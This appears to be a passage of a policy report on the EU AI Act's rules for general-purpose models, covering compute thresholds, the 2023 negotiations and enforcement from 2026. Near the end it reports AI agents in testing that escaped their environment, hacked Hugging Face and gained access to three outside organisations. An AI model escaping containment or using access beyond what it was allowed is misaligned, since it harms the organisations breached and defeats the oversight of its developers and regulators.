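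Despite these arguments, not everyone in open-source AI wanted an exemption. Irene Solaiman, policy director at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, signed the AI Now brief. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) notes that the brief made no separate provision for open source. A biased model is equally biased under any licence, so the case for lighter rules depends on whether open developers actually disclose more.

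### Ten providers against Parliament's draft

The day after Parliament's vote, researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They extracted 22 requirements for foundation models from Parliament's text and selected the 12 that they could assess from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). The researchers scored ten providers' main models from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. Two of them scored every model independently, and the whole team then settled the differences. The two scorers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

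Tech Brew (2023), Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) and The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* reported these totals:

| Provider | Model | Release | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face/BigScience | BLOOM | Open | 36 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | Open | 29 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Restricted | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Restricted | 25 |
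| Meta | LLaMA | Open | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Restricted | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | Restricted | 5 |

AI21 Labs also scored below 12, and Cohere and Stability AI came somewhere in the middle.

Open developers generally scored higher on data and computing resources, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points, while restricted models scored higher on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12. Most providers scored poorly on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and testing, and no provider explained which risks it had failed to mitigate and why. Open developers therefore tended to disclose more of what a software firm would need to examine a model's training data, but a company can release a model openly and still document it poorly, as LLaMA's score shows.

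The scores measure published information more than conduct. A provider that tested its model carefully and kept the results private would score badly. The researchers wrote their own marking scheme because Parliament's text did not specify how much disclosure was enough. They also left out some of the most demanding requirements because outsiders couldn't check them, so they warned that the scores underestimate how hard full compliance would be.

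Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless thought compliance with the 12 requirements was achievable. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42. This is fair evidence that a company like OpenAI could have published more. It is weaker evidence of what open developers could do, because some of those points may depend on controlling access to the model, which open developers give up.

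### The final allocation

The final Act kept Parliament's focus on models but shortened the list. Under Article 53, the provider of any general-purpose AI model must:

1. keep technical documentation for the authorities;
2. give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data.

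*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by the Stanford group (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024), compares Parliament's text with the final Act. It found that, for models without systemic risk, copyright compliance was the only duty requiring action beyond disclosure, and the training-data summary was the only thing providers had to make public. Duties to evaluate models and reduce risks now apply only to models with systemic risk. The maximum fine, however, rose from the greater of 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million to the greater of 3% or €15 million.

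Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues note that many models with public parameters lack a true open-source licence, so the exemption may cover fewer models than its name suggests. Where it applies, the software firm can inspect the model but may learn little about the training data beyond the published summary.

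In the CV example, the developer has the Article 53 duties and must give the software firm information about the model. The software firm remains the provider of the high-risk CV tool. Fine-tuning the model will rarely make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this at one third of the original model's training compute, which for GPT-3 is about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning all of GPT-3's parameters on 10 million tokens of CVs would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

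Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. An employer who uses a general chatbot to screen applicants therefore probably takes on the provider's duties, much as under the Slovenian text, although it is debatable whether pasting in a few CVs changes the system's purpose. The chatbot's original provider must normally cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is a remnant of Article 4c and does not affect the Article 53 duties on the underlying model.

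The Act does less about flaws that appear after a product is on sale. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that providers of models without systemic risk have no duties comparable to the monitoring and incident reporting required of providers of high-risk systems. These model providers and the firms downstream also do not have to tell each other about serious incidents. If the software firm finds a bias in its tool and traces it to the model, it must correct its own product, but the Act does not require it to tell the developer, or the developer to warn other firms that use the model.

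## Which models should face stricter rules

Parliament's Article 28b put the same duties on every foundation model, whether a university or OpenAI had trained it. Governments in the Council worried that this was too broad. Spain, which held the presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed heavier duties for only the most capable models. The TIME article *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* cites an official in Parliament as saying that the idea came from the Commission.

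### The October plan

The Council of the European Union's note of 17 October 2023 divided providers into three groups:

- Providers of any foundation model would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, give downstream providers information and let them test the model.
- Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also assess and reduce systemic risks. Outside experts, vetted by a new AI Office, would regularly attack the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), and independent auditors would check compliance.
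- Providers of general-purpose systems "used at scale" would have the same red-teaming and risk-assessment duties, even if the underlying model was unremarkable.

The presidency described very capable models as those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. Since nobody could measure that directly, it proposed using training compute as a proxy. It gave no figure for the threshold but said it should match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025.

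A provider whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, which would presume that the model was very capable. The provider could correct a wrong presumption by including evidence against it in the notification. To catch very capable models that the threshold missed, the Office could in exceptional cases name a model below it, for instance after a warning from scientists. The burden of proof would then be on the Office rather than the provider.

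The presidency suggested that a system count as used at scale if it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, which mark text still open to negotiation. The second is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses the same number to identify very large online platforms. Providers could easily count the users of a system offered through an API, but no method existed for counting the users of downloadable systems.

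This third group was justified because a compute threshold can't detect the risk that comes from a model being widely used. If 10,000 firms build hiring tools on a mediocre model that marks applicants down for career gaps, the flaw affects far more people than it would in a much more capable model with few customers.

The presidency also had doubts about using compute as the measure. It noted that the research behind it was very recent and covered only large language models, and that models were becoming more efficient. It wanted the Commission to replace or adjust the threshold once better tools existed.

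### Three governments against two tiers

Some governments objected to the plan within weeks. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, they opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later told IAPP that as he left the room he put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

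The objectors, Italy, France and Germany, soon set out their alternative in a non-paper, an informal discussion document. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that risk lies in the application of AI rather than in the technology. For foundation models, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a factsheet with information such as the model's number of parameters, intended use, known limits and results from bias studies. An AI governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and the EU could add them only after repeated, uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment.

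The three governments' best argument was that nobody had tried the proposed rules, and the presidency's doubts about compute support it. But "mandatory" meant little without a penalty. Their claim that risk lies only in the application was no stronger than when industry made it in 2022. They rejected a two-tier approach in one sentence and gave no reason.

Many observers attributed this to two companies, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital affairs minister, part-owned and advised Mistral. According to TIME, he had helped organise an open letter against Parliament's text, signed by more than 150 executives, and warned in October that the Act could "kill" Mistral. Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's chief executive, argued against any regulation of "foundational technology" at an event with Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck. Habeck cited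 Aleph Alpha as a company that might struggle with rules that very large firms could manage.

The governments' paper is close enough to the companies' arguments that some influence seems likely. It is harder to say how much, because both governments were already spending heavily on domestic AI and had their own reasons to protect it. The companies' opposition to two tiers is odd, since neither had a model near the frontier and the stricter tier would at first have burdened mainly their American rivals. They may have expected their own models to reach that tier later. Aleph Alpha also had reason to dislike the basic duties, after its poor score in the Stanford comparison that June.

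Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, had already told TIME that the Council seemed to want almost no rules for smaller models and perhaps transparency requirements for bigger ones, which she called "an absolute no go". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus also voiced concern. On 28 November, a group of experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

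The Commission sought a compromise in its draft of 19 November, which kept two tiers but added only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. Officials expected this draft to become the basis for the talks. However, the negotiators ended their talks on 27 November without progress, as Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reports.

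### The December compromise

The next day the presidency sent the governments a new text, the Council of the European Union's draft of 28 November. It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and restored binding duties for the top tier, now called models "with systemic risk". A model would be in this tier if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers could show compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. Those who chose not to follow it would have to prove compliance by other adequate means.

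The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a later draft dated 6 December, cut the threshold to 10²⁵. It also added the word "cumulative", which makes it clearer that training after the first large run counts. Negotiators began the last trilogue that day and reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December.

The tenfold cut probably put GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, above the threshold. OpenAI has never published the model's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the November threshold but above the December one.

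| | October plan | 28 November draft | 6 December draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No figure | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Effect of many users | Separate group of systems | Puts a model in the top tier | One criterion for naming a model | One criterion for naming a model |
| Standard model evaluation | All models | All models | Top tier only | Top tier only |
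| Testers vetted by the AI Office | Top tier and systems at scale | None | None | None |
| Instrument for changing the threshold | Implementing act | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |

Most of the October mechanism survived: two tiers of models, a presumption based on compute, the provider's chance to rebut it, and a power to name models below the threshold. The group for systems used at scale disappeared, along with vetted red-testers, routine independent audits and the downstream firm's chance to test the model. Losing that chance to test affects the firm with the CV tool most directly, because it now depends on the developer's documents for much of what it might have learned from its own tests.

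France, Germany and Italy got lighter duties for ordinary models and a large role for codes, but not a single tier or a period without sanctions in the form they had proposed. Parliament won a smaller concession, the change from implementing to delegated acts. Member states control implementing acts through a committee, while either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act.

### The test in Articles 51 and 52

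Article 51 makes "high-impact capabilities" the main test for systemic risk. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ FLOP in the Commission's indicative criterion for calling a model general-purpose.

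Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is nearly four times over the threshold, though it would have fallen below the November draft's limit. GPT-3 was trained with roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold. It is therefore a general-purpose model not presumed to pose systemic risk, but a CV tool built on it can still seriously harm applicants.

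Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that its model will meet it. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the arguments fail, the model stays in the top tier. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require a provider to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). On that reading, a provider can't keep a dangerous model out of the top tier by pointing to good safeguards around it.

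The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
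- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and its number of registered end users.

The Commission decides case by case, and the evidence it considers includes how many tasks a model can perform and how adaptable it is, both of which also came up in the argument over the definition. The annex gives no weights, so a provider below the threshold can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. If it does, the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

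Article 55 adds four duties to those in Article 53. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The energy reporting in the 6 December draft became part of the technical documentation.

### How well compute identifies dangerous models

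The main advantage of compute is that developers can predict it before they train a model, whereas a benchmark needs a working model. They must reserve chips long before a large training run. Under Recital 112, developers should therefore know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Compute is also easy to estimate, and a developer can't lower it by making the model underperform in a test.

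Training compute is a much weaker guide to what the finished model can do. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese laboratory released in December 2024, activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Based on the active parameters, its estimated training compute is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for Meta's model and well below the threshold, so the presumption covers Meta's model but not V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Meta's model on most benchmarks.

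Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, widens the gap between training computation and ability. The small model gains abilities that would have taken far more computation to learn from raw text. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Then training it on 5 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers adds only 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total stays far below 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer must also count computation that went into the stronger model.

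The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses while answering. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before replying. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this weakens rules based on training compute. With the same training compute, a model may be harmless when it uses little computation for each answer and dangerous when it uses a very large amount.

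These are serious objections to compute as the only test, but under the Act the Commission could also designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 using the criteria in Annex XIII. In practice, though, the presumption saves the Commission less work as the number of capable models below the threshold grows, because the Commission must find and investigate those models itself.

More and more models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI had counted over 30 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that a moving threshold, set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

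The EU has not changed the figure, which is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page that gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. The Commission must adjust the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", to be supplemented with benchmarks.

Whether the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should rise or fall depends on what the top tier is for. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, and by that standard the threshold is becoming too low, since a model trained with that much compute no longer matches the leading ones. But if the concern is a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, better training methods make models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more dangerous each year, which is a reason to keep the threshold or even lower it. The Act contains both ideas, because its definition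 of systemic risk also refers to harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but only since 2 August 2026 has the Commission had its main powers to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). An implementing act in force since 10 August governs access to models, the choice of outside experts and proceedings that may lead to fines (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). This restores some of the outside scrutiny in the October plan, but only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model. The Commission's AI Office is small for the task, with 40 people working on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40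 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The "Digital Omnibus on AI", a law amending the Act in July 2026, left the compute threshold unchanged but changed who supervises some products. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Parliament had wanted national authorities to be able to step in if the Office failed to act, as an April 2026 note from the Council of the European Union records. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it, but national authorities would still supervise an independent firm's tool built on the same model.

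Incidents in the summer of 2026 first tested the new powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office's requests under the new rules covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

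In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales.

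The companies may have a strong defence. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for such work from the definition. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the tests in which the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

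The 2023 drafts contain evidence both for and against applying the rules before a model's release. The 28 November definition excluded research and development before release, the 6 December definition did not, and the final definition does, which suggests that the negotiators chose the exclusion deliberately. But the 6 December draft also extended the duty to assess systemic risks to those arising from a model's "development", and that word remains in Article 55. It would have little effect if the exclusion covered everything before release. Article 52 also requires notification as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

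The exclusion applies most clearly to a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used. The case for applying it is much weaker if the model was already on the EU market at the time of the test, because the test did not precede its release. The Commission would therefore have to establish, for each incident, which model escaped and whether the company had already released it.
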